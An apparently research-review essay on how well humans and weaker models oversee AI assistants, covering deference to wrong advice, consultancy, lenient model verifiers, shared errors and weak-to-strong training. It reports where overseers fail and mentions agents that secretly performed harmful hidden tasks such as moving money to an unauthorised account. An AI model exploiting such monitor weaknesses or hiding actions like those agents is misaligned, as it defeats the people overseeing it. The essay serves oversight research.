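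Overlapping errors also limit how much a novice can gain by telling right advice from wrong. If the novice's and the AI's errors are independent, at least one of them is right in 92% of cases, so a novice who always picked the right side would score 92%. With the overlap just described, the maximum is 88%. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) makes the similar point that even if people know how far to trust each prediction, their final decisions may not improve unless they know something that makes up for the AI's errors.

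People may also fail to notice the overlap. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models workers who treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own when it isn't. For example, a radiologist might take a shadow on a scan as 3 to 1 evidence for cancer, and the AI might report the same odds because of the same shadow. A radiologist who treated the two as independent would combine them into odds of 9 to 1, although the shadow supports only 3 to 1. The used-car participants may have made this mistake, because the verdicts on the photographs and on the technical details came from the same language model and could share its errors. When the evaluator and the AI are wrong in the same way, their agreement makes the evaluator more confident in the error, whereas a disagreement would have given the evaluator a reason to look again.

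### Not knowing who is better

The objection that evaluators rarely know their own accuracy or the AI's is harder to answer. The best policy in the model uses the true accuracies, but as Ibrahim and colleagues note, people have to go by their beliefs about themselves and the AI. A novice who is right 60% of the time but believes it is 85% will see no reason to defer to an AI that is right 80% of the time, and will lose 20 points of accuracy. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) argues that this kind of illusion of competence can stop people from relying on AI appropriately. An expert who underestimates their own accuracy and always defers loses 10 points. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) criticises existing methods because they tell people only how likely the AI is to be right, when the decision also depends on how likely the person is to be right.

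A novice cannot tell whether they or an AI is more accurate by counting how often they disagree. If their errors are independent, a novice who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time will disagree on 44% of cases. The rate would be the same if the accuracies were reversed. Even after years of counting disagreements, the novice could not tell which was true.

An evaluator who cares only about overall accuracy needs to know only which figure is higher. If someone supplies the right answers afterwards, the novice can learn this quickly. About 25 cases would produce 11 disagreements, and there is about a 95% chance that the AI would be right in most of them. With accuracies of 75% and 80%, it would take roughly 370 cases to be as sure, but choosing the wrong policy would then lower accuracy by only five percentage points. Without the right answers, no number of cases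 is enough, and the evaluator has to judge the AI's competence from its reputation or from how convincing its answers seem.

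## When human overseers know less than the assistant

Early experiments on how well people can oversee AI gave a human judge a single adviser, an arrangement called consultancy. In a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, advisers were instructed to argue for one answer to each question, and that answer was correct half the time. In 2024, Khan and colleagues used language models of different strengths as advisers. Recchia and colleagues recount that judges agreed more often with the stronger models and so became less accurate.

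An adviser that is wrong half the time is useful for measuring how easily people can be misled, but it is a poor stand-in for a real assistant. A judge who always agreed with it would score 50%, compared with 75% for always agreeing with an assistant that was right 75% of the time. A model may also argue badly for an answer that researchers told it to defend, especially if its developers trained it to be truthful. Later researchers therefore let the adviser pick its own side, which they call open consultancy. Kenton and colleagues tried this in 2024 with weak language models as judges. Recchia and colleagues, who then tried it with people as judges, knew of no published test as of 2025 in which another oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model.

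### Questioning a model that is usually right

For their first study, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people online and asked each of them four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Participants answered alone, then questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and gave a final answer, typically spending about seven minutes on each question. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. The researchers suggested ways to catch its mistakes, such as restarting the conversation and asking again, but did not allow outside sources. The researchers had tested the model on every question beforehand, and chose each participant's four so that it answered exactly three correctly.

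Participants were right 55% of the time on their own, slightly better than guessing, and 71% of the time after talking to the model. If they had copied the model's original answers, they would have scored 75%.

Each participant had one question that the model had got wrong, 192 in total. They got 72 of these right, or 37.5%, whereas random guessing would have got about half right. Their overall score implies that they got about 82% right where the model was right. If they would have scored 55% alone on both kinds of question, wrong advice lowered their score by 17.5 percentage points and right advice raised it by about 27. The loss would be smaller if the questions that the model got wrong were also harder for people. Participants resisted wrong answers to some extent, since talking to the model multiplied their odds on its original answer by about 4.5 on average when that answer was right,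 and by about 2.2 when it was wrong.

Even the 72 successes overstate how well people caught errors. In 20 of them, the model had given the wrong answer beforehand but supported the right one during the conversation. In another 12, the participant learned nothing useful from the model, already knew the answer, broke the rules or seems to have entered the opposite of what they meant. That leaves 40 cases, about a fifth of the model's errors, in which participants got the model to contradict itself or worked out the right answer by questioning it in different ways. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

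The researchers also had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's questioning strategy on new questions. The best imitation, based on a participant who had held unusually long conversations, raised accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. The researchers think the long conversations helped mainly by giving the model more steps in which to correct itself. If so, the most successful strategy in the study did not depend on the participant's ability to recognise a wrong answer.

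### What the person knows and the model doesn't

Bowman and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result in 2022. In their sandwiching experiment, people who could chat with a model did better than the model alone or people alone, on exam questions and on questions about long stories. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts had helped.

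When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations, they found little sign of this on the exam questions. Participants who ended up with the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. In a second dataset, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. The researchers suspect that many participants answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise deferred to the model. But people may also have talked longer about harder questions, so the message counts don't prove their explanation. On the story questions, the number of messages was not clearly related to accuracy, and the reanalysis doesn't explain why people with a model did better there.

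If participants did combine their own knowledge with deference, the benefit would shrink as models improved. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions, recognises which ones these are, and copies the model on the rest. If the model is right with probability p on every question, the pair beats the model by

k·(1 − p)

A person who knows 20% of the answers adds five percentage points to the accuracy of a model that is right 75% of the time, but only one point if the model is right 95% of the time. The person adds even less if the questions they know are also easy for the model.

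Recchia and colleagues chose difficult questions for their own study so that this strategy would not work. A score of 55% on questions with two options is equivalent to knowing a tenth of the answers and guessing the rest. Relying on their own knowledge for that tenth and copying the model otherwise could have raised participants' accuracy from the model's 75% to 77.5%. But participants could not reliably tell which answers they knew. When they said they were doing more than guessing, they were right 60% of the time, so they would have done better to copy the model on those questions too.

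### Checking the answers online

The participants in the first study had little time and no way to verify the model's answers. For the second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers who had done well on a trial task and paid them $17.50 per question to answer 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. Participants gave a first impression, read an answer written by GPT-4, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, they could research to check its answer.

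Those who saw only the answer scored 74%, and those who also received the list scored 73%, so neither group did better than the model. The list may not have been very good, since experts thought only about 40% of its questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in a second wave of participants, who received a $15 bonus for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and people who confirm one of them may take it as support for the conclusion.

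The scores also suggest that people relied heavily on GPT-4. Among participants who saw only its answer, the standard deviation of scores was 4 percentage points, or about two questions out of 48. If each answer had independently had a 74% chance of being correct, the standard deviation would have been about 6 points. Participants must therefore have given largely the same answers, as they would if they were following a single source.

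Recchia and colleagues also had ten people research the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but with a standard deviation of 12 points. Two of them scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than any of the 106 participants who saw GPT-4's answers, while another two scored 50.0% and 58.3%, near the bottom. GPT-4's answers may have helped participants who were weak at research and held back those who were strong. If the answers made no difference, the two best of 116 people would both come from this group of ten less than 1% of the time. But Recchia and colleagues recruited the ten separately instead of assigning them at random, so the ten may have differed from the other participants in other ways.

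### Finding the cases that need a person

People who are less accurate than a model overall could still catch some of its errors. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, looked for such cases in questions on science, factual research, long documents and deception by AI systems. On 952 test questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time. Individual crowd workers, who could use the web and other AI tools, were right 43.5% of the time, and their majority answer was right 49.9% of the time.

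The model was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of the questions. Identifying all of these and using the human answer would have raised accuracy to 77.8%. Xu and colleagues tried to identify them by comparing the model's confidence with the people's, and reached 69.3%, a gain of about four questions out of 952. The study was far too small to distinguish this from no gain.

The model and people who had not seen its answers tended to get the same questions wrong. The model was wrong on 31.1% of the questions. The people's majority answer was right on about 29% of those, compared with about 60% of the questions the model got right.

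The deception tasks come closest to the oversight that AI safety researchers worry about. In one, overseers read a record of an AI agent doing routine work, such as booking travel or managing accounts, and judged whether it had behaved suspiciously. The human majority was right 42.2% of the time and GPT-5-mini 57.8%. Agents had carried out a harmful hidden task in about two thirds of the full set of records, so an overseer who called every agent suspicious would probably have done better than both. People did much better at spotting a supposed tutor with a hidden aim, such as getting a user to click on a suspicious link. They were right 83.3% of the time and the model 81.7%, a difference of one record out of 60. The model's confidence gave almost no indication of which of its answers on deception were wrong, so it could not be used to decide when to ask a person.

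Xu and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini split questions into smaller tasks, pass the ones it was unsure about to a person, and combine the results. This seemed to help with questions that required looking up several separate facts. But it produced wrong answers for all 17 deception records tested, although an unaided human majority had got nine of them right. In one case, an agent had secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini split the case into 14 tasks about things like spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and answered them all itself. None of the tasks covered whether the agent was behaving suspiciously. A person who could have spotted the problem could not have done so without looking beyond the tasks they were given.

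### Adopting a suggestion and losing accuracy

A human check should be most useful when the model is unsure. Xu and colleagues therefore chose 122 test questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence and showed participants its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Participants adopted a suggestion 77.0% of the time when the model's main answer was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong.

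On the 76 questions that the model got wrong, people were right 19.3% of the time without the suggestions and 24.6% with them, so the 61.0% does not measure a loss from wrong advice. Their accuracy may have improved, although the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.213). One reason it did not fall is that people could adopt the second suggestion, which was sometimes right when the first was wrong. Another is that they got so few of these questions right on their own that they could not have lost more than 19.3 points.

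These people's loss was small, but they still got three quarters of the questions wrong, so they were not good overseers. Despite the small overall loss, the suggestions probably did harm on some questions. On 15 of the larger set of 191 low-confidence questions, both suggestions were wrong, and most people with suggestions were wrong while most people without them were right. Some of these questions were tedious, and Xu and colleagues think people used the suggestions as a shortcut. On another 18, most people with suggestions were right even though both suggestions were wrong.

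### Majority votes

Using several overseers and taking a majority vote might seem like a way to catch more errors. Suppose each overseer accepts a wrong suggestion with probability a, and that they decide independently. A majority of three then accepts it with probability

a³ + 3a²·(1 − a)

If each overseer accepts 61% of wrong suggestions, a majority vote of three would accept about 66%, and a majority vote of seven would accept 73%. Voting amplifies what most individuals tend to do, so it catches more errors only if each overseer rejects wrong suggestions more than half the time. It also raises the acceptance of right suggestions, from 77% to about 87% with three overseers, so average accuracy can still rise.

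The 61% figure is somewhat too high for this purpose because it includes people who adopted a second suggestion that was right. Without them, people adopted a wrong suggestion about 48% of the time. A majority vote of three people would then do so only slightly less often, about 46% of the time.

The votes that Xu and colleagues actually counted fit this better than the more pessimistic figure. Taking the majority answer raised accuracy on the 122 questions from 28.4% to 35.2% without suggestions, but only from 38.3% to 38.5% with them. The set of questions is small, but the difference is plausible because voting works by cancelling out mistakes that people make independently, and people who have all read the same wrong suggestion are likely to make the same mistake.

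### More and less skilled overseers

None of these experiments was designed to compare skilled and unskilled overseers, though Recchia and colleagues collected some relevant data. In their first study, people with better numeracy were slightly more accurate (r = 0.25), but their numeracy did not predict how far they moved towards the model's answer. In the second, professional experience in medicine or law did not predict how much probability people gave to the right answer. However, that analysis pooled questions from all subjects, so it could have missed an advantage that doctors had only on medical questions.

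In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 crowd workers. After a short lesson on effective praise, participants judged whether tutors' responses praised students effectively. They judged 20 responses without AI and another 20 with a label from GPT-4, which was right on 16. In further rounds, they also saw explanations. The table gives accuracy without AI and with the label alone.

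| Group and advice | Without AI | With AI label | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, label wrong | 48.4% | 34.0% | −14.4 |
| Crowd workers, label wrong | 46.4% | 24.5% | −21.9 |
| Tutors, label right | 74.9% | 79.4% | +4.5 |
| Crowd workers, label right | 77.7% | 86.6% | +8.9 |

Tutors followed 66.0% of the wrong labels and crowd workers 75.5%. The crowd workers were not less skilled at this task, so the gap doesn't fit the clinical pattern, in which less experienced people lose more when the AI is wrong. Without AI, the crowd workers were right 71.4% of the time overall and the tutors 69.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. The crowd workers also followed more of the right labels, so they were more deferential in general and about equally good at telling right labels from wrong ones. Because most labels were right, they ended up more accurate than the tutors, at 74.2%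 against 70.3%.

The tutors and crowd workers were about equally far behind the AI, so the expertise gap cannot explain the difference between their losses either. That difference is 7.5 points, with a margin of error of roughly 13 points if each person's scores with and without AI are treated as independent, so it may not be real. If it is real, something else about the two groups must have caused it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the tutors may have been more confident in their own judgement, but the tutors were also much younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39 for the crowd workers.

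Programming skill did seem to help people check AI-written code. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not detect. Beginners found and fixed 16.7% of these defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so programming skill seems to have been more useful than familiarity with the assistant.

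The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and participants rated their own skill. Since nobody wrote the code without an agent, the results show who catches an agent's errors but not how much accuracy each group loses because of them. Participants' confidence gave little warning of missed defects. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

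Experts' advantage was less clear in a longer, more open-ended task. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 professionals at a technology company as they worked with a coding agent and thought aloud. The participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. They were told in the instructions that the data did not record who had left, so they needed a reasonable substitute.

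Left to itself, the agent tended to create a substitute outcome from some of the available variables and then use the same variables to predict it. For example, it might mark people who work long hours as likely to leave, then use their working hours to predict who will leave. Data scientists call this label leakage. The resulting model can appear more than 90% accurate without providing any information about who actually leaves.

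Fifteen participants got as far as building a model, and 11 of the models had this flaw. None of the 11 participants who built them noticed. They included four of the six experts (67%) and seven of the nine novices (78%). If one more expert had avoided the error, the expert rate would have been 50%. The only two participants who noticed or deliberately avoided leakage were data scientists, which suggests that expertise can help, but it did not reliably prevent the error.

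This may be partly because experts did not always use what they knew. On questions testing their understanding of the finished work, experts averaged 51% and novices 22%. But three of the eight experts scored zero, and Ma and colleagues report that low-scoring experts had left most of the work to the agent. One of them handed the task to several subagents and ran out of time before reviewing their output. Participants who understood their work well had usually been more involved in it, but their notebooks were 30% complete on average, compared with 76% for the others.

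Nobody did the main task without an agent in this study either, but Ma and colleagues asked participants to review a different, flawed analysis without AI. About 70% noticed that it had wrongly left out people who didn't use the software being studied, but nobody noticed that it included an explanation of what a negative correlation would mean even though the correlations it reported were practically zero. Participants who missed the leakage in the agent's work might therefore have missed it in a colleague's work too.

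## When model overseers are weaker than the model they check

Developers also use language models as overseers, because a model can check far more answers than people have time for. The overseer usually reads a question and another model's finished answer, reasons in writing about whether the answer is right, and labels it correct or incorrect. Papers on this subject call the overseer a verifier or judge, and the model that wrote the answer a generator.

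Researchers score these overseers with two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of right answers that the overseer accepts, and the true-negative rate is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Neither rate means much alone, because an overseer can get a perfect true-positive rate by accepting everything. The average of the two rates, called balanced accuracy, is 50% for that overseer, the same as for one that tosses a coin.

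A model overseer's true-positive and true-negative rates correspond to the share of right advice that people follow and the share of wrong advice they reject. Adding the two rates and subtracting 100% therefore gives something close to discrimination. The match isn't exact, because the rates for models cover all answers, not only those the overseer first disagreed with. Most model overseers also never give an unaided answer, so a low true-negative rate does not show a wrong-advice loss.

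### Crossing weak and strong models

Reader studies usually pair one AI with several groups of readers, so they cannot separate the effect of the readers' skill from the effect of how much better the AI is than they are. When models do the checking, researchers can test every pairing of checker and solver. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then had each model check solutions by all 15. They measured a model's skill by how often it solved the problems itself.

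A stronger model tends to fail on harder problems, which could make its errors look harder to catch. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated the true-negative rate only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once in 64 attempts. Overseers still caught a much smaller share of stronger models' errors. The overseer Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The pattern held in all three subjects and for nearly all overseers. True-positive rates were mostly above 70% and rose slightly with stronger generators.

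This can cancel much of the benefit of a better assistant. Suppose, using invented accuracies, that the weaker model is wrong on 40 of 100 problems and the stronger one on 15. If the overseer accepts 32% of the weaker model's errors and 83% of the stronger model's, about 13 errors reach the user from the weaker model and about 12 from the stronger one.

Zhou and colleagues explain the drop by the kinds of errors that models make. Weak models contradict themselves, make basic arithmetic mistakes or stop without giving an answer. A strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so the solution looks sound. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini look for surface errors in almost 99,000 wrong solutions, and it found fewer in the stronger models' solutions. But GPT-4.1-mini is itself a model overseer, and it may have missed more of the stronger models'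 errors for the same reason the other overseers did.

Mistakes in the answer key could also exaggerate the drop. If the key is wrong, a correct solution counts as an error, so the problem easily passes the filter for problems that every model got wrong. Strong models will often give the true answer to such a problem, and an overseer that accepts that answer will appear to have missed an error. This may explain some of the fall from 68% to 17%, but probably not all of it.

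The overseers read only the problem and the solution, so they could not have been deferring to the stronger model's track record. Its errors must have been harder to catch. A better assistant could harm people both because its errors are subtler and because they have come to trust it, and this experiment isolates the first effect.

A developer who cannot improve the overseer may therefore gain little from a stronger assistant. On moderately easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 percentage points less accurate than the larger Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o discarded the solutions it marked incorrect, the difference fell to 2.5 points.

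### Skill and the gap

In the crossed design, the share of errors Qwen2.5-72B caught depended on which model made them, so an overseer's absolute skill is not the only factor. The results don't show that the skill gap between generator and overseer alone explains the difference, because Zhou and colleagues did not test whether making the generator slightly stronger has the same effect as making the overseer slightly weaker.

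Some of their results suggest that neither a model's skill at solving problems nor its skill gap to the generator is enough to predict how well it checks solutions. Overall, models that solved more problems were also better at checking, and the relationship was nearly linear on problems of medium difficulty. On hard problems, extra skill helped little, and balanced accuracy in mathematics levelled off at around 65%. On the easiest mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, so they had almost the same skill and the same gap to any generator. Their balanced accuracies still differed by about 10 points, so checking evidently requires some ability that a model's solving rate does not measure.

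Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, use a formula in which only a gap matters. They treat oversight as a game and give each player an Elo rating, the kind of score that chess players have. If the overseen model's rating exceeds the overseer's by G points, the overseer's chance of success is

1 / (1 + 10^(G/400))

The chance is 50% when the ratings are equal, 24% when the gap is 200 points, and 9% when it is 400. However, these ratings measure skill in one role of one game, and a model that is 400 points better in general may have a much smaller lead in that game.

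In debate, for example, two models argue for opposite answers and the overseer picks a winner. On questions from the TruthfulQA dataset, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. In *Variation in Verification*, by contrast, stronger generators were much harder to check. One plausible reason for the difference is that a stronger debater also faces a stronger opponent, which can point out its errors.

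This is encouraging for oversight by debate, but a weak judge would still do little better than guessing. Engels and colleagues estimate that if the debaters' general rating were 400 points above the initial judge's, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Overseers that accept nearly everything

Most of the problems in *Variation in Verification* have a short final answer. Proofs are harder to check because every step must be right and justified. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions that three of the strongest models of the time had written for recent olympiad problems. Mathematically trained annotators spent over 500 hours judging the solutions' 1,860 steps and marked 58% of them correct. The researchers then had 29 models judge the same steps.

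The table shows results for six of them. Sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c), calculated here from the two rates, have the same meaning as for human evaluators. A negative criterion means the overseer leans towards accepting.

| Overseer | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 2.0 | −0.2 |
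| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 1.8 | −1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 1.0 | −1.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 0.9 | −1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4% | 13.2% | −0.1 | −1.1 |

Weaker overseers went wrong mainly by accepting incorrect steps. GPT-4.1 accepted 86% of them. It judged 63% of all steps correctly, only five percentage points better than an overseer that accepted everything. Qwen2.5-7B could not tell correct steps from incorrect ones.

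GPT-4.1 could distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones to some extent, but it was extremely lenient. With the same sensitivity and a neutral threshold, it would have accepted about 70% of correct steps and rejected about 70% of incorrect ones. Its low true-negative rate therefore reflects both limited ability and a strong tendency to accept.

A step counted as incorrect if it relied on an earlier error, so an overseer that missed one mistake could lose several points for it. But the difference between strong and weak overseers was just as clear for whole solutions. GPT-5 rejected 94% of the solutions that contained an error, and GPT-4.1 rejected 20%.

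Pandit and colleagues describe a solution in which Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only a single input. Human annotators noticed this, but a lenient overseer, an open model from ByteDance, accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

Giving the overseer more time to reason helped. On a measure that combines the two rates, the open model gpt-oss-120B scored 61 at its lowest reasoning setting and 75 at its highest. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgements by the smaller gpt-oss-20B brought no meaningful improvement. Voting does not help if the voters tend to make the same mistake, as with people who have all read the same wrong suggestion.

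Pandit and colleagues also had the three models that wrote the solutions check their own work. On most problems, a model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. The researchers conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving, so overseers may not need to be as strong as the models they check. But this is a low bar, because a model that accepts all its own steps judges as many correctly as it wrote correctly, and it only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones to do better. The comparison also included no overseers weaker than the models they checked.

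### What the overseer knows

An overseer that can solve a problem should be able to recognise a wrong answer to it. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having 11 models answer questions and judge other models' answers to the same questions. Most of the judges were stronger than the models they judged, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about weak overseers, but it shows how much knowing the answer to a question helps a model judge other answers to it.

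On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, Llama 3.1 405B got a judging score of 89 out of 100 on questions it had answered correctly itself and 33 on the others. This gap may overstate how much knowing the answer helps a judge. The other models had usually got the first group of questions right too, so a judge that accepted most answers would score well on that group regardless of what it knew. Judges do tend to accept answers, and across the datasets they overestimated the share of right answers by between 11 and 22 percentage points on average.

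Lin and colleagues therefore calculated how strongly answering a question correctly was associated with judging another model's answer to it correctly, after allowing for whether that answer was right. The association (0 is none, 1 is perfect) was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and never above 0.5. Even where Llama 3.1 405B had answered correctly and the other model had not, its judging score was only about 60. This resembles the doctor who gives up a correct first judgement, although a model may also get a multiple-choice question right by luck and fail on the same question later.

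Showing the judge its own earlier answer made it use its knowledge more, and the association rose by 0.35 on average. On MMLU-Pro, however, this improved judging only for models that answered more than about half of the questions correctly themselves. Weaker judges most need help but benefit least, because their own answers are often wrong and they may then reject a right answer for not matching.

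### Shared mistakes

An overseer that compares answers with its own can accept a wrong one if both models make the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models share mistakes. In one dataset, 71 models answered about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

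Suppose an assistant gets 80 of 100 such questions right. A weaker judge gets 56 of those 80 right, along with 4 of the 20 that the assistant gets wrong. Both are wrong on the remaining 16. If they chose wrong options at random, the judge would accept about 5 of the assistant's 20 errors. If they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time, it accepts about 10. It also rejects the 24 right answers that it did not know. The judge would therefore estimate the assistant's accuracy at about 66% instead of 80%.

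Kim and colleagues found that judges of this kind underrated models more accurate than themselves and overrated less accurate ones, especially those from the same company. In *Hard2Verify*, weak overseers accepted nearly everything that stronger models wrote. The two results need not conflict, because Kim and colleagues' judges never read the other model's reasoning. A weak overseer can't recognize correct answers it doesn't know if it relies on its own answers, but it may accept a convincing error if it relies on the assistant's reasoning.

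A model that checks its own answers is no weaker than the model it oversees, but it can evidently still miss most errors. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers in a new conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

The researchers also had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written each one. Even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each model was and how plausible its errors were, all six were more likely to accept their own errors, with odds between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high. A model that would accept half of comparable errors by others would therefore accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

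Deference cannot explain most of the cases in which the model accepted a wrong answer. When Jin and colleagues hid that answer and had the model solve the problem again, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79.0% of the time. Asking a narrower question worked better. They used a second answer to identify a small visual detail that would show which answer was right, then had the model examine that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also overturned 12.1% of the right ones.

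### Verdicts as training labels

In another experiment, Jin and colleagues fed the verdicts back to the models for five rounds so that each model could revise its answers. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had passed the check. The models corrected at most 5.9% of them. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. The verdicts affected only the conversation here, but developers can also use verdicts to train a model.

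Suppose a developer samples many answers from a model, keeps those that an overseer accepts and trains the model on them. If the trained model reproduces the mix of accepted answers, each round multiplies its odds of being wrong by

(1 − true-negative rate) / true-positive rate

With GPT-5's rates from the table, one round would cut the odds of an error by about 77%, compared with about 13% with GPT-4.1's rates. So even a very lenient overseer helps a little on average, as long as it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. On some kinds of question, though, it may accept wrong answers more often than right ones.

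Suppose the model gets 30% of one kind of question wrong, and that kind makes up a tenth of the training set. One overseer gives the wrong verdict at random on 10% of all answers, so it accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. After one round, the odds of an error fall to a ninth, and the error rate drops from 30% to about 5%.

A second overseer judges the other nine tenths of the training set perfectly, but it tends to make the same mistake as the assistant on this kind of question, so it accepts 90% of the wrong answers and only 60% of the right ones. Each round therefore multiplies the odds of an error by 1.5. The error rate rises from 30% to 39% after one round and about 76% after five.

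At the start, the second overseer gives the wrong verdict on 5.5% of answers, about half as many as the first. Its labels are more accurate but do more damage, because its mistakes all push the model in the same direction. Collecting more labels averages out random mistakes but reinforces mistakes that point the same way. The developer may not notice the problem, because the overseer and the assistant agree more and more as training goes on.

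### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Training on a weaker model's labels can still produce a model that is better than its supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues demonstrated this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They first trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a large model on those labels, mistakes included. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do. Their main measure is the performance gap recovered:

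(large model with weak labels − small model) / (large model with correct labels − small model)

When GPT-4 learned language tasks from the labels of a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the gap between the small model's score and its own score with correct labels. For example, if the small model scores 60% and the large one scores 90% when trained on correct labels, recovering half of the gap means scoring 75% when trained on the small model's labels. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a summary of the work, adds that the large model solved even some hard problems that the small one had got wrong.

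*Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) discusses the hypothesis that the large model already has the ability it needs and learns from its supervisor's labels mainly which task to do. That would explain why it need not copy every mistake. But on an image-recognition test, the large model closed a significant share of the gap between its supervisor's performance and its own potential when that gap was small, and steadily less with weaker supervisors.

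Burns and colleagues improved the results by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the large model for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradict the labels. GPT-4 then came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks, but it remained well short of what it could do with correct labels. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried several such modifications, and only a version of this one showed signs of helping consistently. Burns and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning from human feedback may work poorly for superhuman models without further research.

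In these experiments, unlike in oversight, the small model labels the examples without seeing the large model's answers, so it cannot defer to them. Many of its mistakes are ones the large model would not make, so the large model can do better by relying on its own predictions over the labels. An overseer that has read the assistant's answers and accepted the errors in them will repeat those errors in its labels. Rewarding the assistant for confidence in its own predictions would then strengthen the errors.

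*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also connects improvement with disagreement, through a theoretical result about models that predict numerical values. Under certain assumptions, the strong model outperforms its weak teacher by at least as much as their predictions differ. If the teacher has copied the strong model's mistakes and the strong model learns them back, the two agree on those cases, and the result does not guarantee any improvement there.

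## Whether the clinical finding carries over to AI oversight

Writers on AI governance already use clinical results as evidence about oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that every legal regime relies on human oversight as a safeguard, and cites a finding that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. It also points out that the oversight models it compares were designed for classifiers, which sort cases into categories and pass the result to a person. That description fits mammography software but not an agent that writes code.

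The argument from doctors to overseers needs four premises:

1. Less skilled readers lose more accuracy than skilled ones when the AI is wrong.
2. They lose more because they are further behind the AI, not because they are junior or unsure of themselves.
3. The errors that overseers face resemble the errors in reader studies.
4. Whatever makes a reader less accurate also makes oversight worse.

If all four are true, wrong answers will mislead the overseer more as the gap between overseer and assistant widens. If one is false, the conclusion might still be true, but the clinical studies would no longer be good evidence for it.

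### Loss at very low skill

Reader studies give only weak support to the claim that wrong AI advice reduces accuracy more for less skilled readers. Of the four that measured unaided accuracy, only one found a clearly larger loss for them in percentage points. Overseers of a very strong assistant may also know much less about their task than a radiography student knows about X-rays. If they would get few answers right unaided, wrong advice can make them lose only those few.

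Let h be the share of the assistant's errors on which the overseer would have been right alone. Suppose that people who know less defer more, so that an overseer gives up a share 1 − h of these right answers when the assistant contradicts them. The wrong-advice loss is then

h·(1 − h)

The table shows this loss at different skill levels. It also shows how many wrong outputs the overseer accepts, assuming that an overseer who doesn't have the right answer accepts the assistant's.

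| Right alone (h) | Loss in points | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 10% | 9 | 99% |
| 50% | 25 | 75% |
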